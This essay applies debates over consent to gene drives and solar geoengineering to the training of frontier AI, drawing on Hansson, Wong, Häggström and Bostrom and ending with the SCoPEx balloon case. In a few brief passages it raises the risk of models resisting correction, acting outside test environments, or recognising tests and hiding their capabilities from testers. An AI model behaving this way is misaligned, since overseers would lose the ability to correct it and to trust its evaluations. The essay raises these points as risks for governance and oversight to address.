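# Societal consent to training frontier AI: lessons from gene drive and geoengineering experiments

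## Gene drives, solar geoengineering and frontier AI training: what people would be asked to accept

Societal consent is a population's collective agreement to an activity that may harm its members. It becomes an issue when the risk cannot be confined to volunteers. A drug trial can enrol only people who agree to take part, but an engineered mosquito that breeds with wild mosquitoes, or a layer of particles high in the atmosphere, reaches everyone in range, including people who would have refused. Companies that train frontier AI systems (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far) may be putting the public in a similar position. Researchers working on gene drives (genetic elements that can spread through a wild population) and solar geoengineering (methods of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) faced this problem earlier, and some of them sought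 the public's consent.

### How a gene drive spreads

Animals that reproduce sexually carry two copies of most genes and pass one to each offspring, so a parent with a single copy of a variant passes it to about half its young. A gene drive raises that share. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, explained how to build one with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that pairs a cutting enzyme with a guide molecule, which steers the enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The engineer inserts the instructions for both at the spot where the enzyme cuts. In the cells that go on to make eggs or sperm, the enzyme then cuts the partner chromosome, which lacks the drive. The cell repairs the break using the intact chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive across. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so every egg or sperm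 made from that cell carries it too.

Suppose one mosquito in a hundred carries a single copy of the drive, mosquitoes mate at random, the copying never fails and carriers are as healthy as other mosquitoes. An offspring then lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it. If the share of carriers in one generation is *p*, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − *p*)². By contrast, an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms the animal stays at its starting frequency.

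| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of an ordinary gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Carriers of a gene drive | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

In real drives, copying sometimes fails, and the drive may weaken its host. If copying succeeds in a fraction *P* of cases, a carrier with one copy passes the drive to (1 + *P*)/2 of its offspring, so 90% success gives 95% inheritance. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for a rare drive to start spreading as *f*(1 + *P*) > 1, where *f* is a carrier's reproductive success relative to a wild animal's. Even at *P* = 0.5, a drive that harms mosquitoes can spread through a population when its carriers have almost a third fewer offspring than wild mosquitoes.

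When a cell mends the cut without copying the template, it usually leaves a mutation that stops the enzyme from recognising the site. In simulations by Noble and colleagues, drives could still spread widely despite this resistance, contrary to what some scientists had suggested about accidental releases. With moderate copying success and a 10% reduction in carriers' fitness, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 made an invasion almost certain. When the researchers linked several populations, an average of one migrant every two generations made escape to a neighbouring population almost certain. These results come from models of drives that alter a population; a drive designed to shrink one might die out before it reached the next. Still, they suggest that a drive released in a small field trial may spread beyond the trial site.

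Engineered gene drives have so far remained in laboratories, according to *The Spatial Spread and the Persistence of Gene Drives*. The best-known experiment took place in Terni, Italy, in cages of almost five cubic metres. Scientists added males carrying a drive that breaks a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* Carriers passed the drive to about 96% of their sons and more than 99% of their daughters. Females with two broken copies of the gene could neither bite nor breed, and the caged populations died out in 245 to 311 days. Other teams want to disable the malaria parasite without eliminating the mosquito. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of engineered mosquitoes against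 parasites from local patients.

Gene-drive mosquitoes are meant to reduce malaria, which killed about 597,000 people in 2023, according to *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test*. Over 95% of recent deaths were in sub-Saharan Africa, and progress with bed nets, insecticides and drugs has stalled. Science News reports that researchers at workshops in four African countries and the United States identified 46 ways the mosquitoes might do harm. These include poorer water quality as larvae die, and a rise in malaria if a more dangerous mosquito species replaces the targeted one. Nobody knows how likely most of these harms are. Keith Hayes, who leads a risk assessment team in Australia, thinks some questions may have no answer until somebody releases a drive. This is part of why Target Malaria, the research consortium behind the Terni mosquitoes, began seeking the agreement of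 villages in Burkina Faso years before it had a drive to release.

### Cooling the planet with particles

Clouds, airborne particles, gases and the ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight back into space. Solar geoengineering would raise that share slightly. Reflecting roughly another 1% of sunlight would offset the heat now trapped by greenhouse gases added since 1850. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine particles into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. The sulphur dioxide would form tiny sulphate particles that scatter sunlight. The idea came from volcanoes, which can have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo spread such particles through the stratosphere and slightly cooled the planet, as Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance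 of solar geoengineering* describes.

The particles drop out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Someone would have to keep replacing the particles for many decades or longer, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). If they stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return within one or two decades, perhaps too fast for many ecosystems to adapt.

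The Royal Society is fairly confident that a globally coordinated programme could lower average temperatures and so reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall, though it would not directly address ocean acidification. Regional effects are less certain. Injecting particles in only one hemisphere, or only near the equator, could severely shift tropical rains. Even a well-run programme might leave some regions worse off, and there is no reliable way to predict which ones. Weather varies so much from year to year that it might take decades to detect the effect on surface temperatures with confidence. A government that agreed to the programme and then faced a run of droughts might never learn whether the programme had caused them.

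The solar geoengineering experiments that scientists have proposed are tiny compared with full deployment. Physics Today gives the example of releasing about one kilogram of particles, far less than an aeroplane emits on a flight. Particle.news' *Royal Society Says Coordinated Sun‑Dimming Could Cool Earth* cites the Royal Society's review for a model-based estimate that 1°C of cooling would take roughly 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year. On physical danger alone, hardly anyone would need to be asked about a one-kilogram release.

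Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering are meant to inform decisions about larger releases and, possibly, deployment. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener 2026) sets out this sequence openly on behalf of Reflective, a group that supports such research. For the same amount of sulphur, some climate models predict roughly twice as much cooling as others, and uncertainty over how the particles form and grow accounts for about 40% of that spread. Outdoor releases totalling some ten tonnes, far too little to affect the climate at the surface, could cut the uncertainty about cooling by roughly a quarter. A larger and longer release would follow, to track how winds carry the particles around the globe, and then "monitored cooling", which means deployment while measuring the effects. Between outdoor phases, reviewers would judge the evidence against criteria fixed in advance,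 and the programme could stop. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* estimates that the phase with the first outdoor experiments would cost $70 million to $150 million and the next $270 million to $1.14 billion.

Critics doubt that researchers would stop at a gate between stages of testing. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a climate physicist, argues in Inside Climate News' *New Federal Report on Research Into Sun-Dimming Technologies* that scientists who get permission for a small experiment will ask for a bigger one if the first does not settle the question. Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, takes this worry seriously but does not oppose tests. In the proposals Nemet collected, early deployment would use about ten million times as much material as the largest experiments. Tests at scales between the two could teach researchers a great deal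 while mistakes are still small. They would also build equipment and skills, and could make deployment more likely whatever the results. Nemet proposes an "exit ramp", a set of conditions, written before testing starts, under which the programme must not proceed.

The opposing case, made in Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, relies on the example of Britain, whose leaders received an extensive briefing on the subject in 2009 and did not go on to use it. But by 2025 British public bodies had committed £67 million to the field, which the Royal Society believes to be the largest national sum, and part of it pays for small outdoor experiments. The British record is therefore some evidence that knowledge does not lead to deployment, but weaker evidence that study does not lead to testing. The Salata Institute (2024),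 a climate institute at Harvard University, found that indoor research attracts little controversy, that support drops for small outdoor experiments, and that large ones face wide opposition. Even a small experiment may not go ahead. Harvard cancelled its own small balloon test, SCoPEx, in March 2024, as Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*

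Gene drives and stratospheric particles both aim at a public good, such as less disease or a cooler climate, that nobody could sell to some people and withhold from others. Both involve deep uncertainty, meaning experts cannot agree on the odds and may not have listed all the possible outcomes. Releasing either in one place can also affect distant countries whose governments never approved the release. Peterson and Nicholson (2026), in *First Comes the Science*, find the parallel strongest in these effects on populations "that had no say in the decision to act".

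People could stop solar geoengineering by no longer replenishing the particles, but temperatures would rise rapidly if the programme had been masking a lot of warming. A gene drive would keep spreading without further releases. Researchers are working on second drives that would overwrite the first, but restoring a DNA sequence would not necessarily restore an ecosystem.

### What a training run is, and the four decisions around it

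A frontier AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computing process that sets them. For weeks or months, engineers feed text and other data through the network on many thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or answering a question, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who obtains it can copy.

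Developers can forecast a planned model's average prediction error quite well, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, and largely find that out by testing it. People hope AI will speed up science and medicine and provide expert help at low cost. They fear, among other things, that it could make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to develop, take away livelihoods, concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and pursue aims nobody intended while resisting correction. These harms would not all arise at the same stage, so it helps to separate four decisions: starting the training run, using the model inside the company, releasing it, and building the next one.

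Starting a training run exposes outsiders to relatively little at first, apart from the data centre's demand for electricity and water. However, a thief might steal the weights, or a model practising with computer tools might act outside its test environment. The run matters mostly because it produces a model that somebody will then want to use.

A company can start using a model internally well before the public has heard of it, and even before training has finished. Staff may have it write code or run experiments, with access to the company's own systems. At this point no customer has chosen to use it, and outsiders have little way of knowing what it can do or has done.

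A company that releases the model as an online service can watch for misuse, add restrictions or switch the service off. Publishing the weights is much harder to undo, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Developers build each new model with money earned from the current one and, increasingly, with work the current one does. Pierrehumbert's worry about small experiments applies here with little change, because each model helps provide the means to build a larger one and some of the desire to do so. Someone who accepts one training run has not necessarily accepted the later runs it helps make possible.

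### Consent, consultation and legitimacy

In 2015 the International Summit on Human Gene Editing considered whether doctors should ever make changes to human DNA that children would inherit. As Peterson and Nicholson summarise it, the summit concluded that this would require broad societal agreement that the use was appropriate, as well as proof of safety and efficacy. It is hard to say what would count as such agreement, partly because people treat several different ideas as if they were one.

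Informed consent is permission given freely by a person who understands the risks and can refuse. Collective consent is permission given on behalf of a group through a procedure that binds members who disagree. Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the decision for oneself. A decision is legitimate if even those who disagree with it have reason to accept it.

A hypothetical block of thirty flats draws its drinking water from one rooftop tank, which has a bacteria problem. A contractor offers a new chemical treatment. One owner reads the safety sheet and lets him try it in a filter under her own sink. She has given informed consent, because she could have said no and nobody else drinks from her tap. The contractor cannot treat the tank for some flats and not others, so the owners vote. They approve the treatment 22 to 8, under rules they all accepted when they bought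 their flats. This is collective consent, and it binds the eight who voted against. If the building's manager had instead sent out a questionnaire, read every reply carefully and then done as he thought best, he would have consulted the owners, but none of them could have stopped him.

Whether the vote was legitimate is a separate question. The eight have good reason to accept it if the notice came in time and the safety sheet was honest. They have much less reason if the chairman called the meeting for noon on a working day and the contractor is his brother. Tenants, who drink the water but have no vote, may reject the result whatever the margin. Legitimacy does not always require consent, since a public health inspector might lawfully order the treatment without asking anyone in the building.

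Permission also covers only what people agreed to. The woman with the filter agreed to a trial under her sink, which did not give anyone permission to dose the tank. The owners who voted for one treatment this spring have not approved whatever the contractor proposes next year.

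## Philosophical arguments about consent to risks that fall on everyone

If every owner in the block of flats had held a veto, any one of the eight who voted against the water treatment could have stopped it. In medicine, each patient already has such a veto and may refuse an operation that every doctor in the hospital recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as veto power in the hands of a single non-expert. Other people can usually accept the refusal because the operation would have been on the patient's body. But an owner who vetoes treatment of a shared tank decides for thirty households.

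### The veto problem

In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business had failed. Suppose a planned chemical plant would put a whole town at some small risk. Giving each resident a veto would almost certainly stop the plant, along with most other large projects. Without a veto, some residents would bear the risk after saying no. Hansson thought it wrong to call an arrangement without a veto informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*).

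Unanimous consent quickly becomes almost impossible as a group grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 37% in a hamlet of 100 people and about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), or one in 23,000, in a village of 1,000. For a risk to the whole planet, even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of unanimity among eight billion people would be about 0.03%.

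Real villagers talk to each other, so their answers are not independent. Imagine that nobody would refuse in nine villages out of ten, while one person in ten would refuse in the tenth. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but 90% of villages would now agree unanimously. So unanimity is possible where people share hopes and worries, but also where nobody dares to contradict the chief, and the vote count is the same in both cases.

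Hansson also objected that nobody can list exactly who a chemical plant may harm, whereas a doctor knows who the patient is. Another objection was that informed consent asks people to accept or refuse a finished proposal they had no part in drafting, when they might have preferred a different one.

That last complaint matters more for technology than for medicine, as Asveld (2006) argues in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*. Almost everyone with a blocked artery agrees that it should be opened. But people who opposed new 3G phone masts called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers" and saw no need for them, so they thought no risk was worth taking. Experts' risk estimates are also less certain for technology, because doctors test new medical products under controlled conditions and prescribe them for narrow uses. When evidence is lacking, risk assessors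 rely on assumptions that depend partly on their values. Asveld concludes that consent to technology requires a fuller procedure than medical consent, one that lets people dispute the technology's purpose and the assessors' assumptions, but that each individual should have less power than a patient to decide the matter alone.

The Finnish philosopher Jukka Varelius, whom Häggström cites alongside Hansson on this problem, tried to defend a form of collective informed consent in 2008. He accepted that giving everyone a veto is often inappropriate, but thought a veto can still make sense for some people in some cases. Where it does not, each person's share in the decision can depend on how much they have at stake. Suppose a new reservoir would flood one family's farm and slightly lower water bills in a distant city. On Varelius's view, the family should have far more say than any one household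 in the city. The family would not automatically have a veto, especially if other people needed the water to survive, but it could claim compensation if the reservoir were built.

This is a sensible answer to Hansson where the harms are uneven, but it gives a lot of power to whoever measures the stakes. It also gives little guidance on a risk of killing everyone, since each person could lose their life and the shares would be nearly equal.

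### Explicit, implied and hypothetical consent

Researchers who study how to govern geoengineering have often called for consent without saying what kind they meant. The Oxford Principles, a well-known set of proposals, ask scientists to notify and consult the people their research affects and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those people. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) compares three models of consent that such a request could refer to.

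Explicit consent, the kind a patient gives, means that people actually agree in advance to a particular decision. Approving an institution once would not be enough, because even a legitimate institution can make an illegitimate decision. Asking everyone on Earth about putting particles in the stratosphere is close to impossible, and unanimous agreement is even less likely. Wong adds that consent must be voluntary, and someone who objects to a dimmer sky cannot move away from it.

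Implied consent means inferring people's agreement from something else they have done. On this argument, people who already accept a technology with a certain level of risk have in effect accepted others that are equally dangerous. The comparison needs an objective measure of risk, and nobody knows the probabilities for geoengineering. It also assumes that people apply the same values in every setting and keep them over time. A commuter who accepts the danger of driving gets to work in return, and can slow down or take the train. She has not agreed to an equal danger that somebody else imposes for reasons she rejects. Wong's strongest objection is political, namely that the people who claim to know the correct measure of risk end up deciding for everyone else and calling it consent. The claim that people consent to AI by using it faces the same difficulties.

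Hypothetical consent concerns what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In one version, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, these people are fully rational and choose in an ideal setting. In another, they face ordinary conditions, such as scarce resources and unequal power. This reasoning can be reasonable when people cannot be asked, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim because nearly everyone in that position would want them to. If the manager of the flats treats the tank because the owners would have agreed had they understood the chemistry, his case is weaker, since he could have asked them.

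The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was among those who questioned whether an agreement that nobody made can bind anybody. If the imagined conditions are fair, their fairness may be what justifies the decision, in which case consent adds nothing. Wong also doubts that everyone could accept the same imagined conditions, because geoengineering raises questions about the good life and the good society, and reasonable people disagree about both.

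Wong endorses neither model and thinks the choice between them depends on one's ideal of democracy. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will lean towards explicit consent, while those content with elected representatives may think it enough that citizens would accept the institution that decides. Critics who call putting particles in the stratosphere inherently undemocratic, because nobody can opt out, are therefore assuming one contested ideal of democracy.

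Wong is right about the logic, but his argument helps supporters of geoengineering less than it may seem to, because the alternatives to explicit consent have all the weaknesses he describes even if explicit consent is impossible. Some researchers have responded by changing the standard. In 2009 the geoengineering scholars Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for experiments, but by 2013 they had replaced it with political legitimacy. On their later view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. A national parliament may meet this standard for a risk that stays inside the country, but it is hard to name an institution that meets it for geoengineering in the stratosphere or for an AI system that could harm people anywhere.

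### Agreement by a group, and who belongs to it

Collective consent avoids the veto problem because one stubborn resident cannot deny clean water to everybody else. It also stops a company from buying off or wearing down objectors one at a time, and those who lose a vote have at least had a chance to persuade the others.

Similar thinking appears in fields where the harm is less dramatic. Individual consent to data collection can mean very little, as when people click "accept" on a cookie notice. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that assemblies should consent on behalf of users, partly because data about one person often reveals something about others, which makes the harms communal. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) offers a decision tree for researchers who cannot get consent from each individual. They may seek consent from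 a group or community, issue public notices, or ask an independent ethics board for a waiver. Only the first of these involves consent, because a notice just informs people and a waiver is a decision by outsiders that consent is unnecessary.

It is less obvious what gives a majority the right to bind the rest. The flat owners had accepted the voting rules when they bought their homes, but people are born into a society without having agreed to its rules about gene drives. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Rost (2026) discusses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers one possible answer. On his view, democratic authority rests on treating people as equals in a way they can recognise for themselves. An equal vote after a fair hearing treats even the losers this way, but it would not entitle the majority to do whatever it liked to them. Wong cites the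 philosopher Stephen Gardiner's point that consent cannot normally justify slavery, and presumably a majority vote cannot either.

A harder problem is deciding who gets a vote. The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in making it. Whoever chooses which people to count can determine the result. For example, suppose a village of 1,000 votes 800 to 200 to release engineered mosquitoes, which will eventually reach 20,000 people downriver. If 14,000 of those people object and the other 6,000 are in favour, the release has 80% support in the village but only 32% across both places.

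The principle is also circular. If the vote goes against the release, no mosquitoes will reach the people downriver, so whether the decision affects them depends on its outcome. The natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That group is still manageable for a local chemical plant, but it may include a whole continent for a gene drive and everyone alive for frontier AI.

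### One agreement and many AI systems

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has applied these arguments to AI. He asks the reader to imagine a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to open. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. The possible benefits of the model were much greater than saving five minutes, but many more lives were at stake and nobody knew the odds. Unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he would be putting at risk.

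Häggström nevertheless rejects individual informed consent for decisions of this kind, accepting Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress. He demands collective consent with democratic legitimacy, partly because of the danger of extinction, but also because he expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. The remedy would be elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, but he writes that "at present, we have none of this."

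Häggström's argument about repeated risk applies even to people who would accept more risk than he would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6 and for every version of its competitors. He estimates that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries a separate 2% risk, the probability of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

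| Releases | 1 | 10 | 20 | 34 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving them all | 98% | 82% | 67% | 50.3% | 49.3% | 36% |

To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry only about 0.06%, or roughly one chance in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the releases are independent and equally dangerous, and neither assumption is certain. If the danger came from a single flaw that all the models shared, surviving the first few would be evidence that the flaw was harmless, and the risk would add up more slowly. But later models are usually more capable, so each might be more dangerous than the last. Either way, a voter who approves one system at a 2% risk has not approved the whole series. She cannot tell what she is approving unless someone tells her how many more systems are planned, including those of other companies.

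Häggström is vaguer about whose agreement would suffice. His 2025 paper calls for democratic elections, which take place within countries. In his 2026 essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. An American election could meet the first demand but not the second, because Americans are about 4% of humanity. No procedure exists for holding a worldwide vote. According to Rost, some prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without explicit consent from humanity as a whole. If that meant every individual, it would be Hansson's veto again, and Häggström says that requiring literally everyone's consent would amount to a blanket ban. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying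 dangerous technology without the people's consent. The lack of a good procedure for obtaining that consent does not make the accusation false.

### Refusals that might not count

Some philosophers think a risk may sometimes be imposed on people who refuse it. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that if the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis refuse solar geoengineering, others may override their refusal. This challenges the common view that solar geoengineering must not proceed without the consent of states and their citizens.

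This argument has some merit. A factory owner who has been poisoning a river for years has no standing to veto the clean-up. But stratospheric particles could harm others by shifting rainfall in countries that emitted very little. Those countries would keep their right to refuse under Pacaol and Tumulak's principle, so it does not permit deployment over everybody's objections. However, a poor farmer or an indigenous community in a rich country may also have emitted almost nothing, and they would lose their say because of their neighbours' emissions if the right to refuse depended on the state's record.

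The argument does not transfer easily to AI. The main benefits that supporters promise include cures for cancer and other diseases, and people who refuse to bear the risks of AI did not cause cancer. The underlying idea that authority depends on one's share in causing a problem would, at most, count against the companies that create the new risk.

A more fundamental objection to requiring consent comes from consequentialists, who judge a decision by its results. If a technology's expected benefits are large enough, they do not treat the absence of consent as a decisive reason against it. Refusing a technology can also harm people without their consent. If one village blocks an effective gene drive, children in the next village may catch malaria that the drive would have prevented.

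Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case for AI with unusual bluntness. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who earlier did much to draw attention to the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, the condition being ordinary human mortality. About 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises expected lifespan when

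(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses, gives distant years less weight, and accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Under many of his assumptions, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also finds that people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy majority that votes to wait would impose the delay on people who may not live to benefit from the launch. Anyone who defends collective consent has to accept this, or give those people's interests extra weight, as Varelius might.

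The surgery comparison also raises a problem for the view it supports, because a surgeon who is quite sure that an operation would add years to a patient's life still must not perform it if the patient refuses. Bostrom's imagined operation has eight billion patients, many of whom feel fine. His calculation could help them decide whether to consent, but the surgeon would still need their consent.

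Expected lifespan also doesn't capture everything people care about. A plan that would certainly kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would produce an average of 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. The plan therefore comes out ahead in the simple model, though almost nobody would approve of it. Deliberately killing most people does seem worse than exposing everyone to a gamble, but the calculation leaves out that moral distinction. Bostrom concedes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. The claim about most people is Häggström's guess, which could be checked by asking them.

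Consequentialists also disagree about whose lives to count. Bostrom's figures cover only people who already exist. In 2003 he showed that if all possible future people count, even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile, provided they made extinction less likely. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths if only the eight billion people alive today matter, but ten billion if we include the 10¹⁶ people who, by one of Bostrom's estimates, might live on Earth in the future. So "let the expected benefits decide" leaves open the moral question of whose lives count, and the answer to that question may change the decision. Knowing more about AI does not entitle a developer to settle it for everyone else. As Rost explains, the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that superior knowledge by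 itself gives someone the right to rule.

A more practical version of the objection is historical. No society voted for agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and few people today wish their ancestors had stopped them, so perhaps collective consent has no meaning for changes on that scale. However, those changes came about through countless separate decisions over generations, and there was no moment when anyone could have asked for consent. A frontier training run begins when a few identifiable people approve it, so it is at least possible to ask beforehand.

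Expected benefits still matter a great deal. People should be told about them, and large benefits can justify overruling a few objectors, as a health inspector might, when the risks are small and well understood. This justification weakens when estimates of the benefits and risks vary widely and the people making them stand to profit.

### Consent when nobody knows what will happen

A surgeon can usually tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, but AI developers have no such record for a model that does not exist yet. Testing the finished model helps, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise once people are using it. For months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, users kept finding abilities that nobody had known about. Tests also become unreliable if a model can recognise them and hide what it can do. Häggström regards relying on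 such tests as circular, because developers must trust a model before they can trust its test results.

Experts' opinions cannot replace a track record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing one another's views. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk. As a group, they estimated that even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the probability of a catastrophic outcome would be above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five. Many frameworks for managing other risks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. But these numbers are judgements, which various biases may have inflated, and averaging them hides how differently experts see the problem. When researchers asked AI experts to name the top misconception about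 catastrophic risk for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one answered that people rule it out as impossible, while another insisted that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

An honest information sheet for the public would have to include this disagreement and some of the reasons for it, because a single percentage, whether reassuring or frightening, would misinform people.

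Consent can be valid even when the risks are unknown. People volunteer for the first human trial of a drug when nobody knows what it will do to them. Their consent is valid because the researchers admit this, watch them closely, stop if something goes wrong and let them leave whenever they like. Being free to leave makes up for much of what the volunteers do not know. With AI, as with stratospheric particles, the public does not know what the effects will be and cannot opt out, which is a better reason to doubt its consent than ignorance alone.

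People could instead agree to the rules under which developers proceed. In bioethics, "broad consent" means agreeing to how an organisation governs its research without approving each study. A population might accept an AI programme on condition that named tests take place at fixed points and that certain results would stop it, much like the exit ramp Nemet proposes for geoengineering. Wong notes that philosophers dispute whether broad consent is genuine consent. It is worth less if the developer alone runs the tests or can change the rules afterwards. If Häggström is right that models may deceive their testers, a rule that depends on test results might also fail just when people need it, and they would have to know this when they agreed to the rules.

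### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot consent to anything, so, as Wong observes, no decision with lasting effects could meet a strict requirement of explicit consent from everyone affected. Such decisions include most climate policy and much road-building. At best, societies can appoint someone to speak for future people.

Trustees already act for people who did not choose them, such as orphans with an inheritance. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent argues that a government's authority similarly rests on its duty to act for its people, rather than on their consent. But on this approach, as Rost points out, the arrangement must remain revocable. Someone born in 2150 cannot instruct or dismiss a trustee appointed today. Only the living can do that, and their interests may differ from those of future people. A trustee for future generations therefore relies on hypothetical consent,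 which means guessing what they would agree to. They would presumably want a habitable planet. It is much less clear how much risk they would want us to take for a cure for ageing, or whether people who never come into existence have lost anything.

Children are an easier case, though they tend to be left out of the debate. They already exist, they can't vote, and many of them will live with the results for longer than the adults who decide. Parents can speak for them, but a seriously ill parent may have personal reasons to hurry. Bostrom estimates that the young and healthy can wait longer than the old.

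People alive today can avoid making unnecessary decisions for later generations. A small release of stratospheric particles leaves the next generation free to refuse geoengineering, but a large programme that masks decades of warming does not. Similarly, an AI company can still delete a model it has kept to itself, but publishing the weights decides for everyone who comes later that the model will remain available.

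## The SCoPEx balloon test and the Saami Council's objection

Harvard University's solar geoengineering project planned a first balloon flight that would have released nothing into the sky. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, objected in February 2021. Five weeks later the company due to launch the balloon called off the flight, and it never took place. Hardly anyone thought the flight itself was dangerous. The dispute was over whether people may refuse a safe first step because of where it could lead, and training runs for frontier AI raise the same question.

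### A flight without particles

Harvard researchers first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014, according to SRM360's *SCoPEx*. The physicist David Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch led it. They wanted to release a small plume of particles about 20 km up and measure how it spread and reacted with the surrounding air. The measurements were meant to improve computer models, including those of how releasing particles on a large scale might damage the ozone layer.

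The releases would have started at 100 grams. The environmental magazine Grist gives four and a half pounds (about two kilograms) of sulphates or calcium carbonate, which is essentially chalk dust. Keutsch said a Boeing 747 emits more particles in a minute of flight. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take roughly four billion times as much material every year.

Before any of this, the Keutsch Group, Keutsch's laboratory at Harvard, planned a flight to test the equipment for steering, power, navigation and communications. The instruments would hang below the balloon in a gondola with propellers and a winch, a design that had never flown. On this flight, the gondola would carry no particles and no device for releasing them. By the group's count, more than 300 balloons flew in the stratosphere in 2019, and it considered this one fairly standard.

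Some press coverage was badly wrong. The Watchers' *Sweden cancels controversial balloon test to artificially cool the Earth* (2021) reported that the balloon would carry 600 kg of material and release it to dim sunlight. In the team's plans, 600 kg was the total weight the balloon would lift on later flights, about 300 times the weight of the particles.

The team had planned to fly in the United States, but its American balloon operator could no longer obtain launch services. No other American company could offer a flight in early summer 2021 that would come down on land, where the team could recover the gondola, but the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation could. It had launched balloons since 1974 from its base near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, and it expected the gondola to land where very few people live.

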